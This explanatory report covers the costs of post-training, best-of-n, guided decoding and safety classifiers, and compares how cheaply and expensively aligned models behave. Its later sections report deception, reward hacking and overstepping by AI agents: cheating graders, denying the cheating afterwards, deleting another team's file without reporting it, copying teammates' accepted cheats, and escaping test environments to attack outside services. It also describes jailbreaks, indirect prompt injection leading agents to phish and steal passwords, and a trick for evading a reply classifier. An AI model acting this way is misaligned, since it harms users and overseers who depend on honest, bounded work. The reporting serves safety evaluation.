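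Because best-of-n departs only slightly from the model's usual behaviour, the model keeps most of its abilities, but best-of-n can't supply behaviour the model almost never shows. If a model refuses a dangerous request 10% of the time, eight attempts will include at least one refusal 57% of the time. If it refuses 1% of the time, they will include one only 8% of the time. Attackers can also use repeated attempts, asking a well-behaved model again and again until it gives an answer its training was meant to prevent.

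The larger problem is that the reward model scores some bad answers too highly, and choosing the highest-scoring answer favours those errors. Suppose one answer in 100 contains something the reward model wrongly scores highly, such as an impressive reference that doesn't exist, and that such an answer always beats the others. The user then gets one 4% of the time with 4 attempts, 15% with 16, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Meanwhile, each extra attempt improves the sound answers by less. True quality can therefore rise at first and then fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

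Operators can limit the damage by keeping n small. They can also use the method in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which picks one of the n answers with probability proportional to e^(score/λ). A small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a large one makes all n answers almost equally likely. As n grows, the results approach the ideal model p* from the derivation of DPO, with λ in place of β, and the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Operators can therefore generate many answers without always taking the one with the highest score, but a mistakenly high score still makes a bad answer more likely to be chosen.

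### Guided decoding

Guided decoding intervenes as the model writes, whereas best-of-n selects from complete answers. In ARGS, a reward model helps choose each token. In Weak-to-Strong Decoding, described by Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Well Begun is Half Done*, a small aligned model starts the answer and a large one finishes it. The method is based on their observation that large base models rarely begin a well-aligned answer on their own but readily continue one.

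The small model is Llama 3.2 3B, trained with DPO on about 31,000 prompts covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It drafts up to 512 tokens in response to the user's request. The large model then calculates the probability that it would have written each token of the draft. Where the average probability (a geometric mean) over six consecutive tokens first reaches 0.8, the large model discards the rest of the draft and continues from there.

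The results below are for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The harmlessness column gives the percentage of comparisons in which a reward model rated the method's answer above the reference answer.

| Method | Harmlessness | TruthfulQA (truthful and informative answers) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 45.9 | 2.5 |
| ARGS | 30.2 | 49.1 | 3.5 |
| Best-of-n | 53.9 | 65.2 | 5.7 |
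| URIAL | 81.7 | 76.5 | 9.8 |
| Weak-to-Strong Decoding | 98.5 | 85.4 | 23.7 |

Scoring every token made the model less harmless and more than doubled the time per token. Weak-to-Strong Decoding added about 3% to the time per token. It also slightly raised the large model's scores in mathematics and coding, although the small model had lost some of its skill at both during training.

These gains look large partly because base models make poor assistants. Tülu 3 70B, built on the same base model, scored about twice as high on AlpacaEval 2 as the guided model. An operator that can download a finished assistant therefore has little reason to guide a base model, unless it objects to how the available assistants behave.

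Song and colleagues warn that a nonsensical opening from the draft model will mislead the large one. They also could not get the whole method working in vLLM, a popular program for running models efficiently. The operator needs the large model's probability for every drafted token, so it usually has to run the weights itself. If a large model readily continues a good opening, someone with the weights can probably also get it to continue one that agrees to a harmful request.

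### When training becomes cheaper

Training is a one-off cost and best-of-n a running cost, so training becomes the cheaper choice after

N = one-off cost of training / extra cost per reply.

If training costs $50,000 and best-of-8 adds $0.014 to each reply, N is about 3.6 million replies. Both figures are illustrative. The $50,000 allows for staff, tests and failed runs as well as computing. The $0.014 is close to the current cost for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, assuming a 200-token prompt, 500-token answers and a host that reads the prompt only once. Writing seven extra answers costs $0.0126 at $3.60 per million tokens. Scoring all eight requires a reward model to read 5,600 tokens, which adds $0.0011 if the model costs as much to run as Qwen3-8B.

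The table repeats the calculation for other models, using the same hosted prices as the training estimates above. The last column replaces the $50,000 with those estimates' computing cost for the DPO run on 100,000 pairs.

| Model | Added by best-of-8, per reply | Break-even, $50,000 project | Break-even, DPO computing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.003 | 15.7 million replies | 122,000 replies |
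| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.014 | 3.7 million | 127,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | $0.044 | 1.1 million | 111,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $0.089 | 560,000 | 115,000 |

The last column hardly varies because a model that is expensive to run is also expensive to train. A team that already has a working recipe would recover the computing cost of training after little more than 100,000 replies. A team that has to hire people and learn from failed attempts would need many more replies to break even, especially with a small model.

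A customer-service assistant that gives 10,000 replies a day would take almost a year to reach 3.6 million replies. Its operator may well have moved to a newer model by then and would have to train again, whereas with steering it could keep using the same reward model, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. A service that gives a million replies a day would reach 3.6 million in four days. The calculation assumes that both methods improve the answers equally, which an operator would have to test on its own prompts.

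Operators can also combine best-of-n sampling with fine-tuning. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta collected best-of-n answers from Llama 2 and fine-tuned the model on them. This replaces the extra cost of each reply with a one-off cost, because the improvement stays in the weights.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate model that checks a request, a reply or both for violations of the operator's rules. The operator can block a flagged exchange or send the request to a less capable model. Unlike best-of-n, a classifier doesn't improve ordinary answers, so an operator pays for it only to prevent harm.

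*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compared several open classifiers. The F1 score combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The times are for texts of 64 to 1,024 tokens on an A100 processor.

| Classifier | Parameters | Time per check | F1, requests | F1, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
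| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 26–73 ms | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 423–486 ms | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | not given | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 85–314 ms | 69.6 | 66.5 |

GLiGuard, the team's own product, is fast because it labels a text in one step, while Qwen3Guard writes its verdict token by token. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, though. A version of Qwen3Guard half the size took about as long, which suggests that the software was the bottleneck. In *RealGuard* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter classifier that also wrote about 15 tokens took only 68 ms. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) found that network and serving delays kept closed models from consistently meeting its production system's 100 ms limit, so it chose open-weight models that could run on its own servers.

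Average scores also don't show how classifiers handle innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a test in which ShieldGemma was limited to wrongly flagging 1% of harmless requests. It caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests when the harmless ones were ordinary, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones sounded dangerous. An operator with such a classifier has to either annoy legitimate users with false flags or let most harmful requests through.

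Checking a model's exchanges with a classifier is cheap. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists OpenAI's open-weight classifier at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. A check that reads a 1,000-token policy and a 700-token exchange and writes 300 tokens of reasoning costs about $0.0002, roughly one-sixtieth as much as best-of-8 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It adds about 11% to the cost of a 500-token reply from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but less than 2% to one from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

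Leading laboratories have faced higher overheads. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but attackers could still get past it by disguising the reply. For example, they told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and the classifier that checked only replies did not flag the result.

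Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, dealt with this by having one classifier read the reply together with the request. This took 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so they looked for a way to screen most traffic with less. They chose a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. If x is the list of these numbers for one token, the probe estimates the probability of harm as σ(w·x + b), where w and b are set by training. The team estimated that, for an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

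The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a full classifier. The system then combines their scores, which works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
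| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and two in 226,000 attempts on the single-classifier system, so chance could explain the difference.

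At Google, Kramár, Engels and colleagues reached a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they used a probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. One such combination did better than the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, and the techniques did little to stop attackers who adapted to the defence. OpenAI has used far more computing in some launches, with models that reason about its safety policies taking up as much as 16% of the total (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

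These percentages leave out the work of building and maintaining a classifier. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's final system. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff by moving people from other teams before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the safeguards, and within weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. A small operator can download an open classifier for free but probably can't afford this kind of upkeep.

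### Protection that depends on the host

Anthropic released the same model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer. Anthropic can do this because it runs the model on computers it controls or supervises and never gives customers the weights.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce the filters it supplies, because users can switch them off. OpenAI tells developers who download gpt-oss-safeguard that they decide "how, if at all," to use its conclusions. Users can also switch off system instructions, prompt rewriting, best-of-n and guided decoding.

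Careful hosts of open-weight models have the weights, so they can train a probe on the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed model usually can't do. In the tests that included ShieldGemma, a probe that shared the model's computation added only about 4 ms of delay. A bank or hospital that runs GLM-5.3 for its staff could add a probe and an open classifier for a small fraction of its computing bill.

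Cheaper classifiers make it easier for willing hosts to protect their users, but someone who downloads a model to write malware can leave the classifiers out. The only protection that comes with the downloaded model is what its developer trained into the weights, and further training can often remove that.

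## The whole bill, and who can now pay it

Judgements, training and filters have all become cheaper, but developers must also pay for staff, failed experiments and hosting, and few publish the total. Lambert estimated the total for Meta's Llama models in *The state of post-training in 2025*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He based his figures mainly on team sizes and data prices, and he expects computing costs to push the true totals higher.

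### Total costs since 2023

| Model | Release | All-in post-training cost | What the developer paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Early 2023 | Far below $1 million | Training on demonstrations only |
| Llama 2 | Mid-2023 | $10–20 million | 1.4 million preference pairs, RLHF, safety training |
| Llama 3.1 | Mid-2024 | Above $50 million | Similar preference data, larger models, a team of about 200 |
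| Tülu 3 | Late 2024 | Above $1 million | No purchased human data |

Lambert puts the price of a human preference at $5 to $20, so Llama 2's preference pairs alone would have cost $7 million to $28 million. The lower part of that range fits his total. Meta used about as much preference data for Llama 3.1, so something else must have raised the cost, and the size of the team could explain most of the increase. Assuming each member cost $250,000 a year, 200 people would cost $50 million a year before Meta bought any data.

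The cost of reaching a given quality fell over the same period. At Lambert's upper limit of one cent per judgement, a model could label 1.4 million pairs for $14,000. Tülu 3 also matched Meta's own assistant at an estimated cost of $1 million, compared with $50 million for Meta. This comparison overstates the saving, because Meta's total covers a whole family of models and the Allen Institute could build on methods that others had paid to discover. But no university or public institute could have afforded to match Meta's assistant by spending as much as Meta did.

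Costs at the frontier have continued to rise, though the later figures cover only part of the total cost. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the institute post-trained a 32-billion-parameter model in about nine days on 1,024 H100 processors. At the report's price of $2 per processor-hour, the computing cost about $440,000, excluding staff. Cursor, which makes programming tools, may have spent as much as $100 million on computing to adapt one open-weight model in 2026.

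### What has stayed expensive

Most of the computing a laboratory pays for never goes into a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share that does at MiniMax and Z.ai, using documents the two companies published before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

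| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research computing | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Other research computing per $1 of final training | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

The rest went to testing ideas at different scales, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. A company that follows the leaders should need less of this, because it can learn from their papers, copy their models' answers or simply know that something is possible. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai does not, since its share is close to OpenAI's.

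The percentages are rough. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final runs from approximate operation counts, assuming $1.50 to $3 per processor-hour and a range of efficiencies. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for $5 million to $51 million of MiniMax's final training cost. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Z.ai's total omits research done on its own hardware. Because the final runs include pretraining, the shares apply to model development as a whole, and the share for post-training alone could differ.

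The Allen Institute's experience suggests that post-training needs a lot of experiments too. Its researchers ran each stage several times with different settings because the right ones are hard to work out from theory, especially for reinforcement learning. Testing each version also used much of the computing power, since reasoning models write long answers to test questions.

Cheaper methods have not removed the cost of skilled staff either. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, staff accounted for $48 million of MiniMax's $314 million in expenses in the first nine months of 2025, and $72 million of Z.ai's $312 million in the first half of that year. A team that copies a published recipe still needs people who can work out what went wrong when it fails on a new model, and richer employers compete for those people. The Allen Institute lost Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna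 to Microsoft in March 2026, according to *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, an essay from the investment firm Heavybit.

The largest open-weight models are also expensive to run. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up 753 GB. A machine with eight H200 processors has 1,128 GB of memory, enough for the model and the conversations it is handling. Renting one for a year costs about $140,000 at $2 per processor-hour and $561,000 at Fireworks AI's list price of $8. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need three such machines.

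Paying by the token is cheaper for a small service. At Fireworks' prices, a GLM-5.3 reply with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 1.1 cents. The rented machine becomes cheaper at around 35,000 replies a day if the operator can get the $2 rate, and at around 140,000 if it pays the list price.

### A budget for a small team

Suppose in December 2026 a small team wants to adapt GLM-5.3 for its own product and run it for a year. In the low case, two people work for three months, use only DPO, and serve 10,000 replies a day through a hosting company. In the high case, six people work for six months, add supervised training and reinforcement learning, and rent a dedicated machine at the list price.

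| Item | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | $4,000 | $129,000 | Prices sourced, amount of human work assumed |
| Final training | $3,500 | $105,000 | Prices sourced, amount of training assumed |
| Experiments and failed runs | $12,000 | $355,000 | MiniMax's ratio of $3.40 to $1, assumed to apply |
| Staff | $100,000 | $1,200,000 | Assumed, at $200,000 and $400,000 per person per year |
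| Testing | $13,000 | $218,000 | Hourly rate estimated from Mercor's pay, hours partly assumed |
| Hosting for a year | $40,000 | $561,000 | Prices sourced, traffic assumed |
| Total | about $173,000 | about $2.6 million | |

Both cases include 100,000 synthetic preference pairs. The low case adds 1,000 human comparisons to check the judging model, and the high case adds 1,000 hours of specialists' time. Final training in the high case uses as many demonstrations as Olmo 3 did and one pass of reinforcement learning with long reasoning. The low case includes 100 hours of testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and the high case includes 1,700 hours, about as many as testers spent on Anthropic's newest classifier system. Testing is priced at $128 an hour in both cases.

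Staff make up about half of the total in both cases. Data, training and experiments together come to 11% of the low case, so even if they became free, the team would save less than $20,000. Synthetic data has already delivered most of the saving available to a team like this one. Buying the 100,000 comparisons from skilled people instead, at $3 to $6 each, would add $300,000 to $600,000 and raise the low total to between $473,000 and $773,000.

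Experiments are the most uncertain cost after staff. They would cost about $745,000 in the high case if we used Z.ai's ratio instead of MiniMax's, but a team that closely copies a recipe could spend much less than either ratio implies.

A team could save $16,000 by cutting the testing and human checks from the low case, and customers would see no difference in the product. Leaving out a safety classifier as well would save only about $700 a year at the price of OpenAI's open model. These sums are small, so a developer who omits this work probably lacks the interest or expertise rather than the money.

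### Individuals and university groups

Individuals and very small teams can now build an assistant if they accept a small model or a narrow purpose. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes two chat models for Tamil, one trained from scratch and one adapted from Google's Gemma. The project used about $13,900 in computing credits and paid services, most of it from grants. That figure excludes the developers' time, electricity and two desktop AI computers they already owned, on which they did most of the later training. The money was spent mainly on making the models fluent in Tamil, which large developers serve poorly. The release includes a chat program with a "crisis footer", presumably a notice for users in distress, but anyone who runs the weights with other software will not get it.

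Adapting an existing model can cost even less. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, a cost survey on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, traces the spending behind VibeThinker, a small model from the Chinese company Weibo. Alibaba spent an estimated $410,000 on computing for the general base model and another $25,000 to specialise it in mathematics. Weibo's own training then cost $7,800. QED-Nano, which proves mathematical theorems, cost $28,000 on top of its base model. *SearchSkill* (2026), a research project that teaches models to use search tools, spent $416 on synthetic data from GPT-5.4, and each of its reinforcement learning runs took 22 to 83 processor-hours. All three projects spent the money on improving a model's ability at a particular task.

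University groups can also afford general preference training. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology (2026) compared what the same sum buys in human and synthetic preference data in *Human or Synthetic?*. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first on the preferred answers and then with DPO. A human-labelled example cost an estimated $1.30, based on what Anthropic paid crowdworkers in 2022. A synthetic one cost one to two cents, including 32 votes from the judging model on each pair.

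Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first $200 to $400 of spending, after which results levelled off or got slightly worse. Human data overtook synthetic data on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models, and it never did so on summaries. Small amounts of human data made results worse. After 230 human-labelled examples, Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover.

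This comparison probably makes human data look worse than it is. The human-labelled summaries come from a 2020 dataset, and the models first learned to imitate the preferred ones, so they may have picked up the weaknesses of older writing. The synthetic answers came from an early-stage version of Tülu 3 8B, so the $200 budget depended on a project that had cost over $1 million. Banerjee and colleagues also tested only helpfulness and summarising, so their results are not evidence that $200 buys dependable refusals.

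### Application companies

Companies that sell products built on AI have a strong reason to adapt an open-weight model. Heavybit argues that a company training a base model from scratch pays to recreate basic reasoning that existing models already have, while one buying access to a frontier model pays for abilities its product will never use. Heavybit invests in start-ups, which may bias its view, but its main example is well documented.

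Cursor launched a programming model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. Within a day, a developer found a reference to Kimi in the product's network traffic. Cursor then confirmed the connection, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Moonshot also confirmed this in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and described Cursor's access through Fireworks AI as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

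Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Hugging Face survey estimates that training that base model, Kimi K2.5, took up to $35 million of computing. If both companies paid the same price per operation, Cursor's three quarters would have cost up to $105 million. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used the same base and put 85% of the computing budget into its own training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. The same calculation puts the cost of that training at up to about $200 million.

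Cursor's project was very different from the one budgeted above. Cursor's report lists 54 researchers. They trained Kimi K2.5 further on code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in copies of the real product. This raised the model's score on Cursor's own benchmark from 36.0 to 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Part of this work was alignment in the sense of making a model do what its users intend. Cursor rewarded clear communication and good coding style, and penalised habits such as leaving its to-do lists unfinished. It tested whether the model coped with ambiguous requests and interruptions, and whether it left code alone when a user had only asked a question. The report describes no tests of harmful requests, such as writing malware. It does record that OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks given to GPT-5.4, and that Cursor scored these refusals as failures.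 Scoring refusals this way gives a developer a small reason to make its model refuse less.

Some of Cursor's spending served both usefulness and safety. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and the model found ways to cheat on some of them. When asked to rewrite a deleted function, it recovered the function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor caught this with AI agents that monitored the training. A programming assistant that cheats is a bad product, so the company had a commercial reason to pay for the monitoring.

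Cursor is no longer an independent application company. By the time it released Composer 2.5, it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the computing power. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, and Cursor (2026) presented access to SpaceX's processors as the main benefit. The product was renamed Grok Build on 1 December (Ehsan, 2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*). Heavybit had put Cursor's target revenue for 2026 at about $6 billion, so even a rich application company may find that an open base model and its own post-training are not enough to compete with the leading laboratories. Most application companies have narrower aims and could manage on roughly the small team's budget.

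### Public institutes

The Allen Institute for AI has more money to spend than a university group and can afford to train its own base models. *Olmo 3* reports that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 processors from the start of training to evaluation, at a computing cost of $2.75 million. Post-training accounted for about a sixth of that time.

The institute is also unusual in letting outsiders see how much of its data concerns safety. In the Olmo 3 recipe, safety makes up about 7% of the conversations and 10% of the preference pairs. Most of the effort therefore went into making the model useful, particularly at reasoning, and the long reinforcement learning runs increased that share. Even so, Tülu 3 did better than Meta's own assistant on safety tests, and other developers can reuse the institute's safety data without paying to produce it again.

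### Second-tier and leading laboratories

A company can develop its own large model for tens of millions of dollars. The American start-up Arcee disclosed that Trinity-Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, cost under $20 million in total, including data and staff. Lambert thinks Meta spent about that much on post-training alone for Llama 2. MiniMax and Z.ai spend well over $100 million a year on research computing, and both could cover the small team's budget many times over, even at its high estimate.

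It is unknown how much MiniMax and Z.ai spend on safety. Epoch AI's breakdown divides their expenses into research computing, computing for customers, staff and other expenses, and safety work could fall under any of these. In the periods covered, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and Z.ai had $27 million, while each had expenses of more than $300 million. Companies losing that much money are under pressure to spend on whatever attracts customers. The weak safeguards that CAISI found in Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would be consistent with Z.ai favoring such spending over safety, but they don't show how much it spent on safety.

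Leading laboratories can pay for every item on the bill. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

These companies have safeguards teams, but they spend most of their money on capability and serving customers. Because of their size, even a small percentage spent on safety is a large sum. Anthropic spent an estimated $2.7 billion on computing for customers in 2025. A classifier that added 1% to that would cost $27 million a year, more than Arcee spent on all of Trinity-Large.

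## How well aligned the cheaply aligned models are

Nobody has published a comparison that ranks models by what their developers spent on alignment, so there is no direct way to check whether cheap training produces the same behaviour as expensive training. The available evidence comes from behavioural tests. Cheaply aligned models do well when a test calls for a polite answer or a refusal of a plainly harmful request. They do worse when someone attacks them persistently or leaves them to work alone on a long task, though some of the worst scores belong to models from very rich companies.

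### Polite answers and refusals

The best evidence that cheap alignment can work is Tülu 3, which beat Meta's own assistant on chat and safety tests. But such tests mostly consist of one request and one answer, whereas a user who wants forbidden help can rephrase the request, spread it over a long conversation or invent a pretext.

In 2025 CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. If the 8% is an average of all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three complied with none. A developer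 can therefore release a model's weights and still give it much stronger refusals than DeepSeek did.

The comparison may favour the closed models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own hardware, so the tests excluded any filters on DeepSeek's own service. Outsiders normally reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 through hosted services, which can add filters. The American government also has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, and its press release quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". However, the research organisation FAR.AI reached a similar conclusion about a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its *Security Stress Test* reports that a single fixed piece of text could make the model comply with many different harmful requests, so unskilled attackers can reuse text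 that someone else has found.

Attacks also succeed against expensive closed models. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 of them for its paper *Proprietary Problems*, first with single messages and then in multi-turn conversations.

| Model | Successful attacks, single message | Successful attacks, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
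| Range for all 15 models | 2.2–64.9% | 7.9–88.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look equally safe against single-message attacks, but conversational attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Amazon's three Nova models resisted conversational attacks better than single-message ones. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of conversational attacks by 45 percentage points, so an operator that turns reasoning off to save money could lose a lot of protection without noticing.

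Refusals can also weaken in languages that the safety training barely covered, and a developer that tests only in English won't find out. Teams such as the makers of the Tamil model Agaram may therefore need to write their own tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes safety testing as fragmented, with individual evaluations often covering only one type of input or threat.

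### Conduct in long tasks

Refusal tests reveal little about how a model behaves as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or command line. An agent can do harm by cutting corners, even when the request is harmless.

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish its own tests of AI models. Gray Swan's test of reward hacking uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Reward hacking, or cheating, includes tampering with the grader and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

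| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | Closed | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | Closed | 50.9% |
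| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, small differences could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

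Attackers can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that it will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole passwords.

Open-weight models also did much worse in Gray Swan's newer tests. Over 15 attacks, its testers hijacked Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). These figures are probably the chance that at least one of the 15 attacks works. If so, and if the attacks succeed independently, a single attack works about 17% of the time against Nemotron, 7% against Kimi and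 0.2% against Gemini 4 Argon.

The Gemini 4 models were among the hardest to hijack but cheated in 8% to 19.5% of runs. Resisting an attacker's instructions and doing a task honestly seem to be separate, and a developer has to train and test for both.

Agents may also behave worse in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A company that tests agents alone and then deploys them in groups could therefore greatly underestimate how often they will cheat.

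### Why spending does not explain the results

Two of the richest companies in the industry made the two worst models in Gray Swan's cheating test. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the open-weight models that did badly came from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia, which has plenty of money. The best of the four open-weight models cheated slightly less often than Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Results also differ greatly within companies. Google's cheating rate was 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic's was 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

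Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have cheated too. AISI gave them cybersecurity puzzles with rules about what they could attack, and every model it tested tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each rate comes from 475 runs and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the two OpenAI models may not differ. Most models did not admit to cheating when asked afterwards. In July 2026, during another cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the grader.

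The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI concluded cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, and not just on the model's capability. Long reinforcement learning runs with graders that accept cheats are a likely source of the problem, so a rich developer that doesn't monitor its training the way Cursor did may train its model to cheat more effectively.

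Cheap preference training by a small team probably does little to increase or reduce cheating. Comparisons between two chat answers contain no tools, files or graders, so training on them cannot teach a model to leave another team's files alone. A team that runs DPO on GLM-5.3 should expect to inherit most of Z.ai's choices about how the model behaves in long tasks, good or bad.

Capability scores don't show how well aligned a model is. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers tasks such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A less capable model can do less damage, but its low score isn't evidence that it would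 refrain from doing harm. Two weeks later, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported a finding by the American company Frontier Security that Kimi K3 had broken out of a cyber-testing environment. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done the same.

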